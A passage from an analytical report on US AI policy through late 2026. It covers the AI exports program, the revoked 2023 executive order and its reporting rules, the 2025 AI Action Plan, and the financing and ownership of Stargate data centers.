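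**What does it offer?** The promises become weaker in the more official documents. Here the press account stands beside the program's own page, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, and the call for proposals:

| Benefit | Hindustan Times | Program's page | Federal Register notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Expedited approvals | Prioritized processing of applications | Priority consideration, as far as law and agency procedure permit |
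| Federal money | Access to financing | Priority access to financing | Priority referral to agencies that apply their own lending standards |
| Help abroad | Support for overseas operations | Contact with foreign officials, and advocacy for strategic projects | Introductions and appropriate advocacy, in no guaranteed form |

The notice is the document to rely on, because it sets the terms on which the companies applied. Under it, companies are promised one or more of the benefits when US officials judge this to be in the national interest, but they are not guaranteed a licence, financing or a buyer. A faster review can still end in refusal.

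The program's documents don't show that any money has moved. Neither the notice nor the program's page gives a sum, and under a clause headed "No Obligation," the notice does not commit the government to any support, contract or financing. In budget terms, the designation by itself is neither an obligation nor an outlay.

Money could still come from other agencies. The available tools include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, according to *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* on the legal news site Mondaq. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) names the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that finances foreign purchases of US goods, as one destination for referrals. The bank launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026. Loans it has approved for a designated package would be evidence that money has followed. The bank calls these approvals "authorizations",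 which are unrelated to authorization by Congress. The designations were less than a month old in early December, so a completed loan by then would be surprising.

In return, firms mostly have to meet eligibility rules and file paperwork. The lead company must be American, and no member may be based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category for US adversaries. US persons or companies must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model. A package whose hardware is at least 51% American by value is presumed to meet the domestic content test, but one that falls short can still qualify. Applicants also describe their security measures and export compliance, and state who will build, own and operate the system.

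The notice requires no fee, no shares for the government, no minimum investment and no government access to the companies' models or chips. If an agency bought equity in one of the companies, that would be a separate transaction.

Some of it would have happened without the announcement. The program adds to export help the department already provides, and the notice leaves officials free to support companies outside the program. Salesforce, which leads one of the consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

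The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency in charge, reported in July that it had received 78 applications. That leaves 45 applications outside the first group, so a researcher could compare the foreign contracts that the two sets of companies win over the next few years. Some of the 45 may succeed later, which would complicate the comparison. The notice sets no limit on the number of designations, and quick licence review is less useful to a company when many others get it too. On the other hand, the November chip rule makes quick review more useful by requiring licences for shipments to five more countries, though it exempts US-headquartered recipients that report on the chips.

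**Who could undo it?** A president could revoke the executive order in a day. The department can change, suspend or end the call for proposals by publishing a notice. The terms set no expiry date for a designation and no procedure for withdrawing one. A signed loan or a shipment of chips would be much harder to reverse than the designation that helped bring it about.

By early December 2026, the 33 designations were in force, but there was no public evidence of funding or delivery. The designations don't change anyone's possession or access. As for authority, the department keeps all its licensing powers. It has gained some information about the companies and some leverage over those that want to stay on the list, but no new power to inspect a model or shut one down.

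Later sales could change the first two columns, perhaps in favor of states, although the phrase "national champions" does not suggest that. Foreign governments are among the intended customers, and they could gain possession of AI hardware by buying it, or access to it by renting.

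## The revoked 2023 executive order and the 2025 AI Action Plan

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. How much authority the US government lost depends on what powers the order had granted and how far federal agencies had put them into practice.

### What the 2023 order required

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 set out the main duties for AI developers, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

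Some of the reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to give the government information about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers
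- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers search a model for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order set numerical thresholds that applied until the department wrote its own:

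- **Models in general:** more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data:** more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, running at its theoretical peak, would take 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, so such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of them.

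Section 4.2 of the 2023 order gave the government little beyond a right to information. A company that reported an alarming test result had met the requirement and could still release the model. Officials could not halt a training run, and they did not receive a copy of the model to examine.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Other tasks added to the government's own expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write testing guidelines. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security was to study the misuse of AI for such weapons.

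### What the government had by January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the order. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the bureau confirms that it collected information from companies through the survey. The law treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which companies replied or what the government learned.

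The survey was a single exercise. In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make reporting permanent, on this schedule:

1. Every quarter, a company sends a notice if it is carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to within six months.
2. The bureau replies with questions about training, security, weights and test results.
3. The company has 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
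4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

The proposal kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for models. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data center. It would have applied to very few companies at first. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer operations than the model threshold.

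The comment period ended on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and none appears to have followed. Judged by the stage each reached, the survey was delivered, but the quarterly system was only announced.

The government had also obtained some access to models by agreement. On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST after the 2023 order, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on testing them, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

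These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but they led to joint pre-release tests by the American and British institutes. The institutes published their tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. So the state had gained access, but only for as long as the companies chose to grant it.

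### What ended and what survived

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Executive Order 14110, one of 78 items on its list. Its stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and it mentions AI only in the title of Executive Order 14110.

Revoking the order ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not automatically cancel the actions agencies had taken under it. President Trump told two of his policy councils to review those actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the Federal Register (2025), which required a separate review for AI. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that stood in the way of American "AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies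 use and buy AI, and White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

The main parts of the old policy fared differently:

| Measure | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | One survey completed | Duty ended |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | No final rule appears to have followed |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | Published in July 2024 | Task already complete |
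| Memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | In force | Budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating | Renamed in June 2025 |
| Pilot program giving researchers computing power | Operating | Continued |
| National security memorandum on AI of October 2024 | In force | President Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |

The revocation date of Executive Order 14110 can mislead because the national security memorandum, which President Biden issued to carry out part of the order, outlasted it by more than 16 months. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with one known as NSPM-11, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

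The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it stayed within NIST and kept working with the same companies. In July 2025 the Action Plan gave it more models to evaluate, including Chinese ones, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic both described joint security testing with it. Some readers took the removal of "safety" from the name as proof that the government had given up on testing. The change is some evidence of the administration's priorities, but it doesn't show that the government lost access to the companies' models.

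The legal power behind the reports also survived, because it comes from a statute. According to the Federal Register notice, the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records and premises. An earlier executive order, 13603, delegated this power to the Commerce Department and is not among the 78 items that President Trump revoked. A president could therefore order another survey without new legislation, as long as Congress periodically renews the act.

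### The Action Plan's two sides

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Much of it reads like a promise to leave companies alone. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the government's job is to create conditions where "private-sector-led innovation can flourish", and that the choice between an open and a closed model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes the contents as nonbinding policy goals. Publishing the plan did not itself transfer any capability, so each recommendation has to be judged by what agencies did with it.

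Several recommendations in the 2025 AI Action Plan would reduce the burden on companies. Agencies would find and repeal regulations that hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would review investigations and orders from the previous administration. States with burdensome AI rules could lose federal AI funding, and data centers would get faster permits.

But a long list of other recommendations would give the government more capability or more authority:

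- **Testing:** CAISI and other agencies would evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in partnership with the developers.
- **Staff:** federal agencies would give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.
- **Research computing:** the National AI Research Resource, the pilot program that gives researchers computing power, would get a lasting operations capability.
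- **Secure computing:** the military and intelligence agencies would get standards for high-security AI data centers and make more use of classified computing.
- **Emergency access:** the Defense Department would sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency.
- **Purchasing:** the government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".
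- **Export controls:** officials would explore using location features on advanced chips to check where the chips are, and would control more of the equipment used to make chips.

The purchasing rule shows how a deregulatory document can increase government leverage. A company that wants federal contracts has to satisfy officials about how its model answers questions, although the rule doesn't forbid it from selling a biased model to the public.

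### How far the recommendations got

Scorecards of the plan are favorable but vague. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103 recommendations and finds progress on a majority, with work still under way on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 and reports that several have become operating programs. Counting recommendations this way gives equal weight to holding a meeting and building a data center. The tracker from CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, is more useful for checking individual items because it lists the responsible agency and the type of action for each provision.

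The picture is clearer for a handful of recommendations:

| Recommendation | Who would gain | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Revisit Federal Trade Commission orders | Firms | Partly delivered: one order set aside in December 2025 |
| Promote packages of American AI abroad | Firms | In force: 33 consortia designated |
| Penalise states with burdensome AI rules | Firms | President Trump issued an order in December 2025 |
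| Evaluate Chinese models | Government | Delivered: CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025 |
| Evaluate American frontier models | Government | Operating, by agreement with companies |
| Buy only models free of ideological bias | Government | In force: budget office guidance of December 2025 |
| Make research computing permanent | Government | Call for proposals in 2025 to run an operations center |
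| Priority computing in an emergency | Government | Recommended; no agreement has become public |

The size of a policy measure matters, as well as whether the government carried it out. For example, the Federal Trade Commission cited the Action Plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. Rytr doesn't train frontier models, so the decision had no bearing on frontier capability.

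Since the plan came out, the government has gained more access to models for evaluation but has not compelled developers to provide it. A June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary framework for early access to certain frontier models and rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The plan is becoming a poorer guide to the administration's security policy, since the White House's response to security vulnerabilities has veered away from it, according to Whitford and Dress's *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (2026).

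The emergency computing agreements could have the largest effect of anything in the plan. Ordinarily, a cloud company that runs short of chips decides which customers to serve. Under a priority agreement, the company would still own the chips, but the military could move ahead of other customers during a war. The Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to put defense orders first, so an agreement would mainly settle in advance how much capacity the military gets and how quickly.

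The closest step so far is in NSPM-11. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including high-security facilities and a test range. The facilities depend on money from Congress, so even a finished roadmap would be at the announcement stage.

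The Defense Department has moved faster on everyday access. According to the defense news site DefenseScoop, it signed agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department also plans to avoid depending on any one vendor. Being able to switch suppliers would give it more bargaining power, but it would still have to rent or buy what the companies make.

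### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The Action Plan would have steered federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws". President Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could also lose some broadband funding, and the order called for draft legislation to override those laws.

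The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, which was an administrative step. The order didn't invalidate any state law, because a president can't repeal one. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, continues to bind developers unless a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or California changes it. The order's success should be measured by court judgments and federal statutes. A threat to withhold money could also persuade a legislature to drop a bill, but it is hard to know whether the bill would have failed anyway.

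Even if the administration fully succeeded, firms wouldn't necessarily benefit. If Congress replaced state rules with equally strict federal ones, authority would move from the states to the federal government. Firms would have less to comply with only if the federal rules were weaker or Congress passed none.

### Did these events favor firms?

The argument that capability shifted toward firms starts with the information the government stopped collecting. Quarterly reports would have told officials about the largest training runs up to six months in advance. Satellite images can reveal a data center's cooling equipment, but the reports would also have covered matters that outsiders can't see, such as how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

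The reporting duty ended just as it was about to apply to more machines and models, which made the loss worse. Almost no model exceeded the training threshold when the bureau proposed the rule in 2024, but computing power at the frontier has grown roughly threefold a year. Colossus 1 alone is around three times the cluster threshold. After the revocation, Pilz and colleagues recommended a similar duty for the largest computing systems.

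A company also has more reason to cooperate with a voluntary test if the government could demand the results anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements in August 2024, while the bureau was preparing the reporting rule, and may have hoped that cooperation would keep the rules light. But both companies kept working with CAISI after the revocation, so they evidently had other reasons to cooperate, perhaps including government expertise and the prospect of federal contracts.

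Defenders of the revocation can reply that very little was in force. The government had carried out one survey and proposed one rule, and it could not have used either to stop a company from doing anything. Even the Action Plan criticizes the order only for having "foreshadowed" an onerous regime. The revocation gave companies no chips, models or money, and they already owned most of the measured computing power.

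The savings for companies were small too. The bureau estimated that the survey under its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies required to respond, about the work of two or three full-time employees. That is negligible next to the $413 billion that four companies spent on capital expenditure in 2025. Companies may have cared more about leaks of sensitive information, or about stricter rules that might have followed, but no one can reliably quantify either concern.

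Both sides are right about different parts of the question. Possession didn't change, and access through voluntary testing survived and later grew. Authority shifted towards firms because a duty that applied to them in 2024 no longer applied in 2025. The shift was small compared with what the government had been doing, but larger compared with what it was about to do. How large depends on whether the bureau would have finished the rule and used the reports. There is little evidence on whether it would have used them, because it handled the first survey confidentially.

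The loss is also fairly easy to reverse. The 2024 survey went out less than three months after the order that required it, and a new one could cover past and future training runs. But it could not give officials advance notice of models that companies have already released.

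## Stargate and the financing of private data centers

Stargate was a plan to buy chips and the buildings to house them. President Trump presented it at the White House the day after he revoked Executive Order 14110. Its partners aimed to spend $500 billion, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital projects in 2025.

### The announcement

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centers for OpenAI, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. The trade site Data Center Dynamics reported that SoftBank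 was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman.

President Trump made a firmer promise than Son did. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes Trump introducing a company that "will invest $500 billion at least". Fortune (2025) reports that Son called $500 billion a goal and $100 billion the start.

### From $500 billion to operating megawatts

By late November 2026, 22 months later, one Stargate site in the United States was running. A much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, appears separately in the table because OpenAI signed the lease in August 2026, after Epoch AI drew up its list of seven Stargate sites.

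| | Announced | Contracted | Spent | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | Oracle supplies the computing power to OpenAI | About $31 billion (estimate) | 618 megawatts confirmed, 824 estimated |
| Six other US sites | About 8.4 gigawatts | Oracle has agreed to supply 4.5 gigawatts across several sites | No reliable figure | None at the latest check |
| Pike County, Ohio | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI has a 20-year lease | No reliable figure | None; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

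The "announced" column includes power for cooling and other overhead, while the "operating" column includes only power for computing hardware. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts and 824 megawatts are therefore two measures of the same eight buildings.

Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the last two from 1 November, because one of them looked about as complete in March as an earlier building had looked seven months before it opened. This inference is reasonable, but Oracle gave no date for those two buildings, and one of Epoch AI's earlier dates was too early. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it moved its date for 600 megawatts of total capacity from 1 April to late May because of an April 2026 post by Oracle.

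According to Epoch AI, if all eight buildings are running, Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents of computing power, more than any other AI data center except Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns.

Epoch AI's $31 billion estimate for Abilene seems to apply a standard cost to the site's power, so it would not reflect an overrun or a discount there. The estimate works out to about $38 million for each of Abilene's 824 megawatts, the same rate as in Epoch AI's cost projections for two unfinished Texas sites, in Shackelford and Milam counties.

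By this estimate, the one operating site accounts for less than a third of the $100 billion the partners promised to start deploying immediately, and about 6% of the $500 billion. Actual spending is higher, because Epoch AI records a building's cost only when the building opens. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* put that site's current cost at zero in July 2026, although steel framing for three buildings was under way by April. Spending on data centers also tends to come late, because the chips are installed last.

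About 70% of the power at Abilene, Shackelford and Milam goes, or will go, to computing hardware. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, the seven sites will have about 6.7 gigawatts for computing hardware. At the same standard cost, they would come to roughly $250 billion. Spending would reach the $500 billion goal only if the partners added sites or costs were much higher.

### The unfinished sites

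In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or site preparation at all six other locations. The table combines that survey with later updates.

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Planned owner of the hardware | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | No power online, July 2026 |
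| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundation work, March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundation work, February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | No power online, July 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Epoch AI expects all of them except Lordstown, which has no projected date, to be complete in late 2028. That would be just within the four years the partners gave themselves.

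A data center's stated completion date can be months earlier than the date it starts computing. At Shackelford, the developer Vantage promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a Texas regulatory filing lists February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI allows six more months to install and test the equipment, so the building would not start computing until August 2027.

Planned deals can also fall through. Oracle and OpenAI discussed expanding Abilene by 600 megawatts but dropped the idea in March 2026, before finalizing the lease. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* mentions failed financing talks and a winter outage. It also cites a report that power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would have a better chip on sale. Microsoft then partnered with the developer, Crusoe, on a 900-megawatt site next door,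 so the location stayed with private companies even though Stargate lost the expansion.

Oracle and OpenAI kept their larger agreement, announced in July 2025, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity. By March 2026 Oracle said it had finished arranging the leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years. That sum overlaps with the cost of the buildings and chips.

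### The Ohio lease and Nvidia's guarantee

The Pike County campus shows how companies finance a data center that is too large to fund on its tenant's credit alone. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. SB Energy has to borrow a great deal, and its lenders worry that OpenAI might not be able to pay the rent for that long.

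Nvidia has therefore agreed to protect the value of the property. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes what would happen if OpenAI walked away:

1. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price.
2. If it can't find a suitable one, it tries to sell the site.
3. If the sale brings in less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete.

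The guarantee covers only finished data centers. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* describes it as a guarantee of lease payments, but the Journal's sources say Nvidia is backing the value of the asset. That would expose Nvidia to much less risk, because a missed rent payment would not by itself trigger a payout. Nvidia had earlier considered guaranteeing the whole campus, at a possible cost of $250 billion, and its shares fell 5% when the Journal reported the talks.

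In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase and takes a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. The first phase has 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, and Nvidia has an option on another 3.75. Together they make up the 8 gigawatts in the headline of Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. The 10 gigawatts in other headlines matches the amount of new power generation SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build.

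*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the power plant at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed a cost for the campus itself, and construction will run until 2032.

### Who holds the capability

At most of these sites, several companies each have part of what it takes to run a frontier model:

| Role | Abilene | Pike County |
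|---|---|---|
| Builder | Crusoe | SB Energy |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Possibly OpenAI |
| Source of credit | Oracle's lenders | SB Energy's lenders, with Nvidia's guarantee |
| User | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In practice, "Stargate" is mainly a label for projects that supply OpenAI. Oracle or SoftBank owns, or will own, the hardware at all seven sites on Epoch AI's list, and the new company that the partners announced in January 2025 does not appear in the table.

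Oracle possesses the chips at Abilene, and OpenAI has access to them. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would keep a million H100-equivalents and could look for another customer, but it would have no right to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep the models but need other chips to run them. Lenders have a weaker position than either company. They can demand repayment and may be able to seize assets, but they can't use the chips in the meantime.

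OpenAI might own the chips at the Pike County campus as well as use them, because Nvidia has discussed financing their purchase. Whether or not OpenAI buys them, a firm would own the chips, and a government could use them only by renting them or buying OpenAI's services.

### How private is it?

MGX is the main exception to Stargate's private financing, and its money should count as state money. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 with the state investment fund Mubadala as a founding partner, and MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

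MGX's stake doesn't make Stargate a state project. The announcement made SoftBank responsible for finances, OpenAI responsible for operations and Son chairman. It gave no sign that MGX has control. Even a large stake in the new company might give MGX little control over the Abilene site, where Oracle owns the chips.

Governments have a bigger role in some overseas projects that use the Stargate name. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The plan was for OpenAI and Oracle to operate the cluster and for G42, an Emirati technology company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, to build it. If Abu Dhabi controls G42, a state would possess at least the buildings, while US companies would run the computing and the US and UAE governments could both claim jurisdiction.

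The project should therefore be listed separately from the $500 billion the partners promised for the United States. Its announced gigawatt shouldn't count as a state gain until the machines are running and it is clear who owns the chips.

### Permits, land and tax relief

US public bodies have helped without paying for the data centers directly. The clearest example is the permit for a 360-megawatt gas power plant at Abilene, which Crusoe applied for in August 2024 and received six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. On-site power let the developers avoid the wait for a grid connection, which can take years. The permit was approved five months before the White House event, so it can't have been a result of that event.

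At the event, President Trump promised executive orders to secure energy for the data centers. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14318, which directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available. It replaced an order by President Biden, signed a week before the Stargate announcement, that also aimed to put private AI data centers on federal sites.

Federal land matters most in Pike County, where part of the campus is on a former uranium enrichment site that the Energy Department owns. The Journal reported that the commerce and energy secretaries were deeply involved in the project. If the department charges market rent, the lease is an ordinary commercial deal. A lower rent would be a subsidy equal to the difference over the length of the lease. The department's rights as landlord could also give the federal government some leverage over the campus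 that it lacks over data centers on private land.

Tax relief is easier to value in dollars than a fast permit. Texas exempts equipment in qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax. If $20 billion of the equipment at Abilene qualified, the exemption would be worth $1.25 billion, and any local property tax relief would add to that. This example only illustrates the scale. Estimating the actual cost to the state would require the tax agreements for each site and an idea of whether the company would have built there without them.

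The same governments can also stop a project. Lordstown has banned future data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November 2026, has called for an immediate moratorium on data center development, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. Texas has two of the unfinished Stargate sites, with 3.2 gigawatts of planned capacity.

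The article also cites the research group Data Center Watch, which counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI responded with pledges on electricity costs and openness, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded that some of its projects could be late. A call for a moratorium is only an announcement, but states and towns kept their authority over construction as companies added to what they owned.

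### Other private money

Stargate is one of several very large sources of finance. In November 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, sold shares to the public for the first time. According to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $81.3 billion. A private sale of another $26 billion in shares brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

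Anthropic receives about $105 billion of this before fees. The other roughly $2 billion goes to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as the seven founders and names Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in the private sale. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

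This is stronger evidence than the Stargate announcement because investors bought the shares. The sum is larger than the $100 billion that Stargate's partners said they would start with, and about 15 times what the US government committed under AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. One reason for caution is that Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, so some of the money Google invests is likely to return to it as payment.

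Anthropic's commitments are larger still. Its filing lists about $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, more than eight times what it raised. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, spending $900 billion would take about 50 years, so the commitments make sense only if the company grows enormously, and they should be counted as contracted rather than spent.

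OpenAI's totals are harder to establish because it is not yet a listed company. Altman said in November 2025 that its commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to use about $600 billion of computing capacity on Nvidia's chips through 2030. The two figures cover different suppliers and periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI cut its plans. Some of the earlier deals were also tentative, such as a 10-gigawatt agreement with Nvidia in September 2025, which was a letter of intent.

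Private data center expansion depends on investors continuing to fund it. Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments by March 2026, and was spending more cash than it brought in. After the November elections, the US stock market lost about $2.5 trillion in a day on fears that data center construction would slow. The next day, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building and was raising new capital, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. A long fall in share prices could stop private expansion even if no government acted.

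Selling shares to the public also gives the government slightly more authority over a company. A listed company has to publish accounts and disclose major risks, and US regulators can penalise it for misleading investors. The $900.9 billion figure is public because of those rules. The government learns about Anthropic's finances from these disclosures, but not about what its models can do.

### Counting each data center once

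The same chips at Abilene count toward Stargate's $500 billion goal, Oracle's capital expenditure, OpenAI's commitments to Oracle and Nvidia's sales. The safest way to record possession is to list the site once, with 618 megawatts confirmed and chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

The Ohio figures are even easier to misuse. The $33 billion power plant, the $4.2 billion of transmission lines, Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee and its $1.5 billion investment add up to $143.7 billion, but the total is meaningless because Nvidia may never pay anything under the guarantee and SB Energy could use the investment to pay for part of the construction. The chips for the campus are probably also included in Huang's $600 billion.

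### A new direction or the same one?

Work at Abilene began well before the White House event. Land clearing for the first two buildings was under way by 31 May 2024, and Crusoe ordered ten turbines for the power plant that December. Ellison said at the event that ten data centers were already under construction.

But the early evidence covers only the first two buildings, which have 206 megawatts of computing power, a quarter of Abilene's total. Crusoe ordered another 19 turbines in June 2025, after the announcement. The partners may have already planned the other six buildings, or the publicity may have helped them raise the money. At least a quarter of the site therefore did not result from the announcement, and the cause of the rest is uncertain.

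Stargate's Abilene site is one of the world's five largest AI data centers. Amazon, SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft own the other four, none of which is part of Stargate. Abilene has about 5% of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Private companies were therefore able to build on this scale without a joint announcement with the president. The comparison is weaker evidence about federal policy as a whole, since faster permits and available land could help all of these companies.

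Stargate has increased firms' computing capacity, but the increase fits a trend that began before 2025. The announcement's clearest effect may have been on the balance among companies, because it gave Oracle and SoftBank a much larger part in supplying OpenAI. The Pike County project is a better test of whether government help adds capacity, since it is on federal land and involves two cabinet secretaries, but its first 800 megawatts are not due until 2028.

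## The AI chip rules that were rescinded and replaced

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule, but it kept its older export controls. It later let Nvidia sell better chips to China in return for a share of the money, and in November 2026 it issued a new rule covering chip rentals in data centers abroad. These actions count against commentators' interpretation of the May 2025 announcement as a sign that the US government was stepping back from AI.

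### How the Diffusion Rule would have worked

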